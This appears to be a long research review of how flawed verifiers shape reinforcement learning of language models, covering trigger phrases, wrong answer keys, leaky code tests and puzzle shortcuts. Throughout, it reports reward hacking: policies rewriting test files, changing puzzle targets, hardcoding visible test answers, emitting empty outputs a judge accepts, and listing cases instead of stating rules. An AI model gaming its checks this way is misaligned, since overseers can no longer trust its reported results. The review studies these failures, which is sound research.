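Systematic false negatives mostly delay learning because they never reward a wrong answer. The policy can still earn rewards for correct answers in a form the checker accepts, so it learns to use that form. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. Such learning is possible only if the checker accepts some correct answers. If it rejects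 everything in one subject area, the policy has no way to learn that subject. Even partial rejection can limit performance. OLMo reached only 84.6% when the checker required the formatting marker instead of forbidding it.

Systematic false positives remove the learning signal in a different way. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished. The policy stopped improving but did not get worse, because getting close to the true value does not conflict with getting it exactly right.

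Egashira and colleagues then kept only the half of the accepted interval above or below the true value. The new checker made strictly fewer errors at the start of training, yet it produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided interval pushes the policy towards overestimates or underestimates. For example, if the true value is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small errors in both directions gets the most reward when its answers center on 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the best center is 105, and an answer of 99 gets no reward.

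### Why "Certainly" stalls learning and "python" ruins it

Both keywords earned a reward regardless of the answer, and both policies learned to produce their keyword. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before its usual step-by-step working. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output, because it couldn't run code.

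Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) Σ A*ᵢ, summed over the rollouts i in Sₜ

where Sₜ is the set of rollouts containing the trigger and A*ᵢ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give to rollout i. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average, and a negative value that they are worse.

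Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. A perfect verifier gives a mean reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Four of the rollouts contain the trigger, and only one of those is correct. The conditional advantage, which is the mean advantage of those four, is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5.

The faulty verifier accepts all four rollouts with the trigger and the three correct ones without it. The mean reward is now 7/8, so each accepted rollout gets +0.38, and the one rejected rollout, the incorrect one without the trigger, gets −2.65. Rollouts with the trigger average +0.38 and rollouts without it −0.38. The update therefore moves the policy away from answers that are right three times in four and towards answers that are right one time in four. Once every rollout contains the trigger, all the rewards are equal,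 so they can't move the policy back.

The signal disappears in the same way with "Certainly", but by then training has reinforced sound arithmetic along with the word. The policy also retains some ability that its single answers don't show. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the clean run and 4.0% for the "python" run. The plateau is still a poor result, because much of the apparent gain to 64.3% may have been available without training. The untrained Qwen model already gets 53.3% of single answers right at a lower sampling temperature, which makes its output less random.

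To test whether conditional advantage predicts the outcome more generally, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times, rewarding a different three-token phrase each time. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
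| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase with almost the same conditional advantage, "let me verify", did little harm because correct answers without the phrase displaced it before it could spread. Phrases that went with good answers spread whether they were common or rare at the start, and caused plateaus. The initial false-positive rate does not distinguish these cases, since "add the first" and "let me verify" began with similar frequencies but ended 17 points apart.

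For a checker's error to do harm, the policy must also be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did not harm it. Checkers that accepted any response of a certain length mostly just delayed learning, because policies have difficulty controlling their response length that precisely. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it, probably because correct arithmetic soon earned a higher average reward.

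The main pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all of these runs used a single arithmetic task and verifier errors simple enough to write as a rule.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Models used as judges produce false positives even when nobody deliberately introduces them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge tended to accept stock opening phrases. By the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a process reward model, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

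The clearest evidence of how much chance affects whether training collapses comes from Li, Wu and Liu's *AdvJudge-Zero*, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi. They repeated the same training with a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict, changing only the random seed. On the MATH competition problems, five of ten runs collapsed. Most of these settled on empty outputs, which the judge accepted, and the behaviour locked in within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives. At this collapse rate, a developer would see nothing wrong in a single trial run half the time, and in three trial runs about one time in eight.

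This result doesn't fit well with the phrase experiments. An empty response is never correct, so its conditional advantage is negative, and a model trying to solve a problem rarely produces one. Triggers of that kind faded away in the arithmetic runs, but here they became dominant half the time. A trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before training therefore help identify dangerous triggers, but they are not enough to establish that a judge is safe.

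A judge's overall accuracy is at best a rough guide to whether a policy will learn from it. Gupta and Joshi cite Yan and colleagues, who found that judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than when it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If an 81% judge made random errors at the same rate on correct and incorrect answers, J would be 0.62 and the policy should have learned. The policy got worse instead, which suggests that the errors followed a pattern.

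### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Most of these studies can check a policy's answers against the truth but not its reasons. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where a program can check both. Access rules allow or block a request, which is described by ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that settles each decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest set that the model cites.

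They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against deliberately degraded verifiers, while the exact verifier separately scored every rollout. They call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below.

One optimistic verifier checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to settle the decision. If three features settle it and no others matter, the verifier gives full marks both to an explanation citing those three and to one citing those three plus five others, although the second's true score is only about 0.55. An extra citation can never lower the verifier's score, and it may supply a feature that was missing. The policy learned to cite about eight features instead of five or six. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one run, where the verifier's score was 0.940, and to 0.639 in another.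 Training with the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

The pessimistic verifiers included one that misread each feature's citation status at random. The model still reached 0.821 when the error rate was 5%, but it ended at 0.678 at 15% and at 0.641 at 30%, the last no better than under the optimistic verifier. The advantage of pessimism appears only after adjusting for the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the selection error. At the same selection error and the same share of training steps with any signal, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, possibly because an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit that the policy can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good examples.

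How a verifier ranks rollouts matters more than the level of its scores, because a group-relative update depends on comparisons between rollouts. One verifier used outdated access rules and scored explanations far too low, but the policy trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about as good as the result with the exact reward. Training with a language-model judge that had a low selection error produced a score of 0.865. A verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision gave every rollout full marks almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

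These findings replicated only in part. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several setups. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of their planned tests explained the difference. Optimistic verifiers were again worse, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5). Only the direction of the effect looks reliable. The training algorithm also mattered. Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, training with the verifier that made 15% random errors reduced the true reward to 0.083.

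### When the answer key is wrong

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) appeared within weeks of each other in 2026, with apparently opposite conclusions. Gupta and Joshi explain the difference by the type of error, since the first paper studied verdicts flipped at random and the second studied answer keys containing mistakes that the model itself tends to make.

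Such a key should do more harm than a random one, according to the J analysis. If the key holds the policy's most common wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct rollout and accepts that mistake. The false-negative rate for the question is 1, so J equals minus the false-positive rate, and the update pushes the policy away from the right answer. These keys are also easy for the policy to match. Zhu and Kang's model received an average reward 149% higher on the wrong keys than on correct ones.

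Zhu and Kang started from a dataset by Shao and colleagues, who had used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key and found that training on them still brought large gains. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers with GPT-5 Pro and a second model as judge, read samples by hand, and found that at least 16.4% were correct. They removed these, trained the same model with GRPO on the remaining 12,769 problems, and compared it with a model trained on correct answers. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another school competition. Rewarding the model merely for putting an answer in a box worked as well as training on the wrong answers, or better.

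Wrong keys also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. After training on wrong keys, the model beat the untrained one at pass@1 but scored up to 6.1 points below it at larger k.

The two papers' results are more alike than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, similar to the loss of up to 2 points from random flips in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. With half of the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was a little over 3 points, about what Lv and colleagues saw with 40% of questions inverted. "Destructive" describes the case in which every key is wrong. The studies used different models, algorithms and benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that a small share of wrong keys is catastrophic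 for a Qwen model on mathematics.

Wrong answer keys may harm some models more than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the answer key for a chosen share of 2,048 training prompts with the model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every key was wrong. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

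Answer keys unrelated to the problem did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The simple theory does not predict this drop. Hardly any answer matches a random key, so J is close to zero and the policy should only drift. One possible explanation is that a rare accidental match is usually the only accepted rollout in its group of sixteen, so it receives the largest possible advantage.

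Human mistakes fall between these extremes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models were each 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. People had made these errors without reference to any model, but many arose from ambiguous questions, which a policy is also likely to misread.

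## Whether training inherits loopholes or amplifies them

A policy that exploits a faulty check after training may have made the same mistake beforehand. Training may only inherit loopholes, meaning that the starting model already gives certain wrong answers and they survive because the verifier accepts them. Or it may amplify loopholes, making exploitation far more common than it was. If loopholes are only inherited, developers can find most of the errors that matter by sampling the model before training, but with amplification, an error too rare to appear in that sample can still come to dominate the model's outputs.

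"More common" can mean that accepted wrong answers make up a larger share of all the policy's answers, or a larger share of the accepted ones. The second share, called the hack fraction, can stay constant while the number of accepted wrong answers rises steeply.

### Why training might only inherit errors

The theoretical argument for inheritance starts from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. For one prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability, r(y) the verdict (1 or 0), and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

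Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating gives that worth as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Every accepted answer has r(y) = 1, so the optimum multiplies all of them by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z. That factor cancels in the ratio of any two accepted answers, which leaves their relative odds exactly as they were in the reference model.

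In the ribbon problem with the lax checker, suppose the reference model answers 1/2 with probability 0.30 and 3 1/2 with probability 0.10, and otherwise gives an answer the checker rejects. With β = 0.5, the optimum raises these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.21. The probability of the wrong answer, 3 1/2, has about doubled, but it is still a quarter of the total probability of accepted answers.

An inherited loophole can still do harm. Suppose that before training, 1% of a model's answers to a problem are wrong but accepted by the checker, and only 0.01% are correct. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives the wrong answer with probability 0.986. Wrong answers already made up 99% of accepted answers before training, but nobody would have noticed because the checker rejected nearly everything.

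Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known result as a baseline for measuring what real training does. They compute the hack fraction for each prompt and then average, because pooling all the accepted answers can create a false trend. Training adds the most acceptances on prompts the model rarely passed, and if those prompts have higher hack fractions, the pooled fraction rises even when no prompt's own fraction has changed. In their setting, this effect alone would add 0.057 to the pooled fraction.

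Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with no KL penalty, so it may not reach this optimum. Even on a single prompt with its own parameters, plain gradient steps make the more common of two equally rewarded answers still more likely relative to the other. The log of their probability ratio changes at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − A), where π₁ and π₂ are the two answers' probabilities and A is the share of answers the verifier accepts.

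### Leaky code tests without growing exploitation

Zhang, whose audit found that MBPP's original tests accept many faulty programs, also measured how those tests affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks under two rewards, one from the original tests and the other from the extra tests in MBPP+, with five runs per reward. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps and had no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main measures and thresholds before collecting the data.

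The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang scored both versions on held-out tasks with the extra tests, and the version trained on the stricter reward finished only 0.20 points ahead. The upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, half the largest gap Zhang had decided in advance to count as benign. But both versions had improved by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 would still be about a third of the improvement.

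Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, since Zhang's audit confirmed that nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. A person approved the audit's rules task by task, and the confirmed share fell from an initial 68.84% as the rules excluded more failures caused by the tests themselves. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B gave confirmed shares of 45.37% and 62.78%, though the audit of the Llama programs was the least thorough.

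In 12% to 14% of the rollout groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so only suspect code received positive advantage. The share of such groups did not grow in the original runs or in new 800-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, though it should have if the policy were learning to exploit the leak. The DeepSeek-Coder runs were sensitive enough to detect growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were less informative, since they would have missed a total rise of about four points 63% of the time.

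Zhang also sampled the models before any training. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false positives as among the trained model's. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed-wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit. These observations fit inheritance well, but they come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs.

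### Hacks that came from a teacher's examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found strong amplification in a task with a much larger loophole. The model must combine a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It also receives the file that tests its answer, and must return both the solution file and the test file. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something it can reach, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The verifier reward comes from running the returned test. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, but training never uses this true reward.

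Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have used the same loophole.

In the next experiment, the researchers added a common preliminary step, training the model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test, and those attempts passed too. They made up roughly 190 (1.2%) of the training examples.

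After this step, the models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had begun exploiting the tests, and both had hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. For Qwen2.5-7B, that figure comes from always choosing the likeliest token; with random sampling, the rate was 85.0%. After the same preparation, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Teacher examples can therefore lead a model to hack when it otherwise would not have, but they do not always do so.

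True reward stopped improving in the two models that had learned to hack without a teacher. It fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which stopped producing solutions they had been able to find. This fall is hard to explain by inheritance alone, because if a verifier accepts every correct answer, the KL-regularised optimum cannot lower the probability of a correct answer.

A control run links the failure to the teacher's hacks. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked examples before the imitation step and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. Keeping only examples that pass the tests would not have removed the hacked ones, because a successful hack passes the tests by definition.

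The teacher, o4-mini, may also have passed on its method of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no teacher examples, changed the puzzle instead. For example, when it couldn't reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found an expression equal to 175 and made 175 the target. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison alone cannot show that the examples determined the method.

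The proportion of hacks in the examples mattered too. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with each set, and a higher proportion only made it start sooner. The 5% set contained 100 hacks. A larger set, with roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, had left the same model hacking less than 20% of the time.

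The hacking also spread to a different task, HumanEval, where the model could see up to three tests. A monitoring model judged that 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions were hacks before any of this training and 38% afterwards. These hacks mostly wrote the visible tests' answers into the program, a tactic that training on the puzzle had never rewarded. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) independently used Countdown-Code and also found that a policy trained on the test result alone quickly learned to exploit it.

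### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues propose that these studies disagree because some of the loopholes work on more tasks than others. A faulty MBPP test accepts a particular wrong program on a particular task, whereas rewriting the test file works on every Countdown puzzle.

Reach matters because all prompts share the same network parameters. An update that makes an answer likelier on one prompt can make it likelier on others. A prompt whose verifier accepts the answer pushes its probability up, and a prompt whose verifier rejects it pushes the probability down, because rejected answers have a negative advantage. In the simplest case, the model gives the wrong answer with the same probability w on every prompt, the verifier accepts the same share A of rollouts on every prompt, and every prompt influences every other equally. If a share u of prompts accept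 the wrong answer, the total push is proportional to

u · w(1 − A) − (1 − u) · wA = w(u − A)

Training makes a wrong answer more likely when u, the share of prompts on which it is accepted, exceeds A, the policy's pass rate. If the policy passes half the time, training suppresses a wrong answer accepted on one prompt in 64 and promotes one accepted on all 64. A rises as the policy improves, so the same wrong answer can become more common early in training and less common later.

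Li and colleagues tested the idea on the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answers each one with a two-digit string. There are only 100 such strings, so the researchers could compute every probability exactly. On each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one wrong string, such as "37", that is not the product of any of the 64 pairs. The accepted wrong string is different for every prompt at one extreme and the same for all 64 at the other. The false-positive rate is 1/99 in both cases.

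Supervised training first gave the model a slight tendency to produce wrong strings that the verifier accepted. Before reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 0.441 and its hack fraction was 0.128. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own wrong string, and true accuracy was 0.974. When all prompts shared one wrong string, the hack fraction rose to an average of 0.160 and true accuracy was 0.840.

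The runs behind the second average vary widely. Of the ten runs with a shared string, five ended with a hack fraction of 0.08 or less, four ended between 0.14 and 0.22, and one reached 0.56. Without the highest run, the mean is 0.11, below the starting value. At this learning rate, training clearly suppresses shared errors less than isolated ones, but whether it amplifies them depends on the run.

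The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can also determine whether the hack fraction rises or falls. The table gives the average change in that fraction from its starting value under training with the Adam optimiser.

| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own wrong string | All prompts share one | Runs with a shared string in which hacking rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
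| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

Sharing a wrong string made hacking worse in every row. With the shared string, the verifier reward reached 1.000 at both 0.001 and 0.003, so a developer watching only that number could not have told a mild outcome from a disastrous one. At 0.01, even isolated errors spread. GRPO with groups of eight showed the same pattern, with changes of −0.103 for isolated errors and +0.663 for shared ones.

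Li and colleagues then gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same checkpoint, and trained each copy on that prompt alone. Each doubling of the number of prompts accepting the same wrong string now raised the hack fraction by 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.0210 for the shared network. Even when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong string, the separate copies reduced hacking by 0.090 and reached an accuracy of 0.959.

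This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the effect in this setting, but the formula above is only a rough guide to its direction. It correctly predicted the sign of the cross-prompt effect for 53% of individual prompts, hardly better than guessing. A fuller version, which uses the model's actual probabilities and the measured influence between prompts, was right for 70%. Its prediction depends on how much of the model's tendency to give the wrong answer falls on prompts that accept it, not just on how many prompts accept it.

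A KL penalty can undo useful suppression of hacks. With isolated errors, raising the penalty's strength to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value, as the filtering result predicts, and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The kind of verifier error repaired also affected accuracy. Removing a wrong string that all prompts accepted led to higher accuracy than removing the same number of errors scattered across prompts, a difference that an audit would miss if it only counted errors. The gap was 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points at 0.003.

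Li and colleagues offer their explanation of the earlier studies as a hypothesis, since nobody has measured the reach of the errors in either study. The hypothesis fits the broad contrast between MBPP and Countdown-Code, but other differences could also explain that contrast. For instance, rewriting a test in Countdown-Code requires no arithmetic, while writing a plausible wrong program for MBPP takes about as much work as writing a correct one. Reach alone is also clearly not enough for training to amplify a loophole. The Countdown loophole was open on every puzzle, yet six of eight models did not exploit it when they trained without teacher examples, and Llama-3.1-8B did not exploit it even with them. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues on delay, plateau and collapse, the checker accepted "let me verify" on every prompt, but the phrase still faded.

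### When verifier reward rises and correctness falls

A more general theory, from September 2026, asks when a policy gets worse while its training reward improves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. If A is again the share of answers it accepts and h is the hack fraction, now measured over all prompts together, the share of correct answers is

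C = A(1 − h)

A change in C therefore has two parts. A rising acceptance rate A adds correct answers at a rate of (1 − h) times the growth of A, and a rising hack fraction h removes them at a rate of A times the growth of h. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 65% while the hack fraction rises from 30% to 40%, the verifier reward rises 5 points but correctness falls from 42% to 39%.

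Moya and colleagues also derive when the hack fraction grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, accepted wrong and rejected answers. In small steps along the exact reward gradient, the log-odds of a wrong answer among accepted ones change at the rate

A(1 − A) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The last term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they already are, so training tends to reinforce hacks more as they become more common. The other term depends on what the network shares between kinds of answer. It is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. If it is negative enough, it can stop hacks from spreading. Li and colleagues' multiplication model is an example of such sharing.

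Training records cannot, in general, reveal this process. The lax ribbon checker returns the same verdict for 1/2 and 3 1/2. If 3 1/2 were the correct answer and 1/2 the mistake, the rollouts, verdicts and updates would be the same, so a monitor that uses only these records cannot be guaranteed to find the error. A correction that suppressed the wrong answer in one case would suppress the correct one in the other. A KL penalty has the same limitation because it also contains no information about correctness. Some monitors may still find the error, and anyone who can do the subtraction can tell which answer is correct.

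Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that check whether selected accepted answers are correct. They compute the update that would most reduce the audited errors, then remove the part that would change how fast acceptance grows. Because the correction leaves that growth unchanged, any probability it takes from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reinforcement of those errors.

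The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B on a task that replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning. Supervised training had already shown the model how to copy the hint. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, correctness reached 97.2%. With an audit of only a random quarter of accepted answers, about 72 per run, it reached 95.2%.

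Removing part of the correction was not necessary for the final result, since a simpler version that subtracted the whole estimated direction ended at 98.4%. The more elaborate version was faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the simpler one. About half of the accepted answers were hacks from the start, which made the experiment easier because even a small audit would find plenty of them.

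### How far the small experiments apply to large models

The mathematical limits do not depend on model size. A larger policy still receives identical rewards for a correct answer and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, so the rewards cannot be used to tell them apart. However, there is no reason to expect the thresholds Li and colleagues measured to hold in a model many thousands of times larger, because their results change direction with the learning rate even within a single tiny network. Their experiment also uses two-digit strings as answers, whereas a large model can apply a general strategy, such as editing the tests, across prompts that have no text in common.

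Evidence that training inherits loopholes is riskier to extrapolate than evidence that it amplifies them. Zhang's small models kept making mistakes they had made before training, but a more capable model can search for loopholes that weak models never find. Rajan's audits suggest this, since a stronger attacking model broke the same software tests on more tasks. Khalifa and colleagues also cite work by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini learned to rewrite grading scripts during training on coding tasks. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will take over, describes a hack's initial frequency as informative but treats training dynamics as important too. Finding no hacks in a sample from the starting model is therefore weak evidence of safety if training will generate far more rollouts than the sample contained.

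Training does not amplify hacking by default either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks and measured hacking on benchmarks whose tests conflict with the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. After training on ordinary tasks, which nobody had deliberately made hackable, both models cheated less on the software-engineering benchmark than before. On a benchmark of shorter programming problems, their cheating rates were 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training on hackable tasks. On a third test, however, one model's hacking rate rose from 23% to 30% after training on the ordinary tasks.

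## How models pass a check without the intended reasoning

A verifier can return a correct verdict every time and still reward the wrong behaviour. The lax ribbon checker wrongly accepts 3 1/2 as a match for 1/2. An exact checker avoids this error, but it gives the same reward to a policy that subtracts the lengths and to one that guesses 1/2, because both answers are correct. The designers wanted to reward the method, but the checker tests only the result.

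A better comparison of answers would fix the lax checker, but even a perfect one would not distinguish the guess from the subtraction. That would require checking something other than the answer.

### The rule and the list

SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles, illustrates this problem. In each puzzle, the model gets a description of some trains and their cars, with each train labeled as going east or west, and must write a short rule that explains the difference. In the smallest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model might answer "a train with a red car goes east" or "train0 goes east".

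The checker applies the answer to the trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones. Under either answer, train0 goes east and train1 does not, so both answers pass. Checking labels instead of wording makes sense because a programmer cannot anticipate every way of writing the same rule.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call this extensional verification and propose a second check, isomorphic verification. It renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and tests the same answer on the renamed puzzle. Suppose train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule still works because t1 has a red car, but the list fails because it names a train that no longer exists and gives no direction for t1. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final output,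 so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

Renaming catches only shortcuts that rely on names. A rule that identified each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and lengths would pass both checks, though it would explain no more than a list of those trains. The rule is supposed to be minimal, but both checks test only whether it labels the trains correctly.

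### Which models list the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty, with one attempt per puzzle. GPT-5 Mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much the model writes before answering), 32 at medium and 84 at high. The share of puzzles it solved with real rules also rose, from 55% to 68% to 80%.

On the hardest 250 puzzles at high effort, the model found a real rule for 44% and listed the trains instead for 59 others. About a third of the answers that passed the label check were lists. At low effort, it failed 92% of the same puzzles but never listed the trains, so failing to find a rule is not enough to cause this behaviour.

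Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of these, so the totals mostly describe one small model, but GPT-5 Mini also took more shortcuts on the harder levels. The full GPT-5 produced only four. In one, it wrote the list as a rule, saying in effect that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. Helff and colleagues interpret this as evidence of pressure to conceal the exploit. However, the prompt asks for a rule, and a model fitting a list into the required format would write the same thing.

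They also conclude that only models trained with RLVR produce shortcuts, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so they had to assume that GPT-5 was trained with RLVR and GPT-4o was not. The models also differ in many other ways. Two of the three OLMo-3 models, which were certainly trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts either. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, was trained with RLVR for longer and produced 13.

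The later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* applies the same test to 56 combinations of model and effort setting, and its results narrow the claim further. Every model with more than three shortcuts comes from OpenAI, except OLMo-3.1. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81% of the puzzles without any shortcuts. Higher effort settings do not reliably produce more shortcuts. (The leaderboard lists 83 shortcuts for GPT-5 Mini at high effort, not 84.)

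| Model | Shortcuts at low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

RLVR alone does not cause a model to list trains. Some more specific factor must matter, perhaps whether the developer's training tasks included checks that a list could pass. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 Mini gave no shortcuts, so the older counts are not a reliable description of current models.

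The training experiment is better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the label check as its reward and one with the renaming check. They scored both copies with both checks, on a scale up to 10. When the label check was the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that the label score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. When the renaming check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had one run per condition and used one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward. The levelling off resembles the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues produced with faulty arithmetic checkers, except that here the checker computed every label correctly.

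### Right totals from wrong selections

In two older computer science problems, a program can check which items the model selected as well as how many. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, it must select as many values as possible from a list so that they increase in the order they appear. Given 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the right selection is 335, 452 and 606, and the count is 3. A model can get the count right without finding the selection because small whole numbers are easy to guess.

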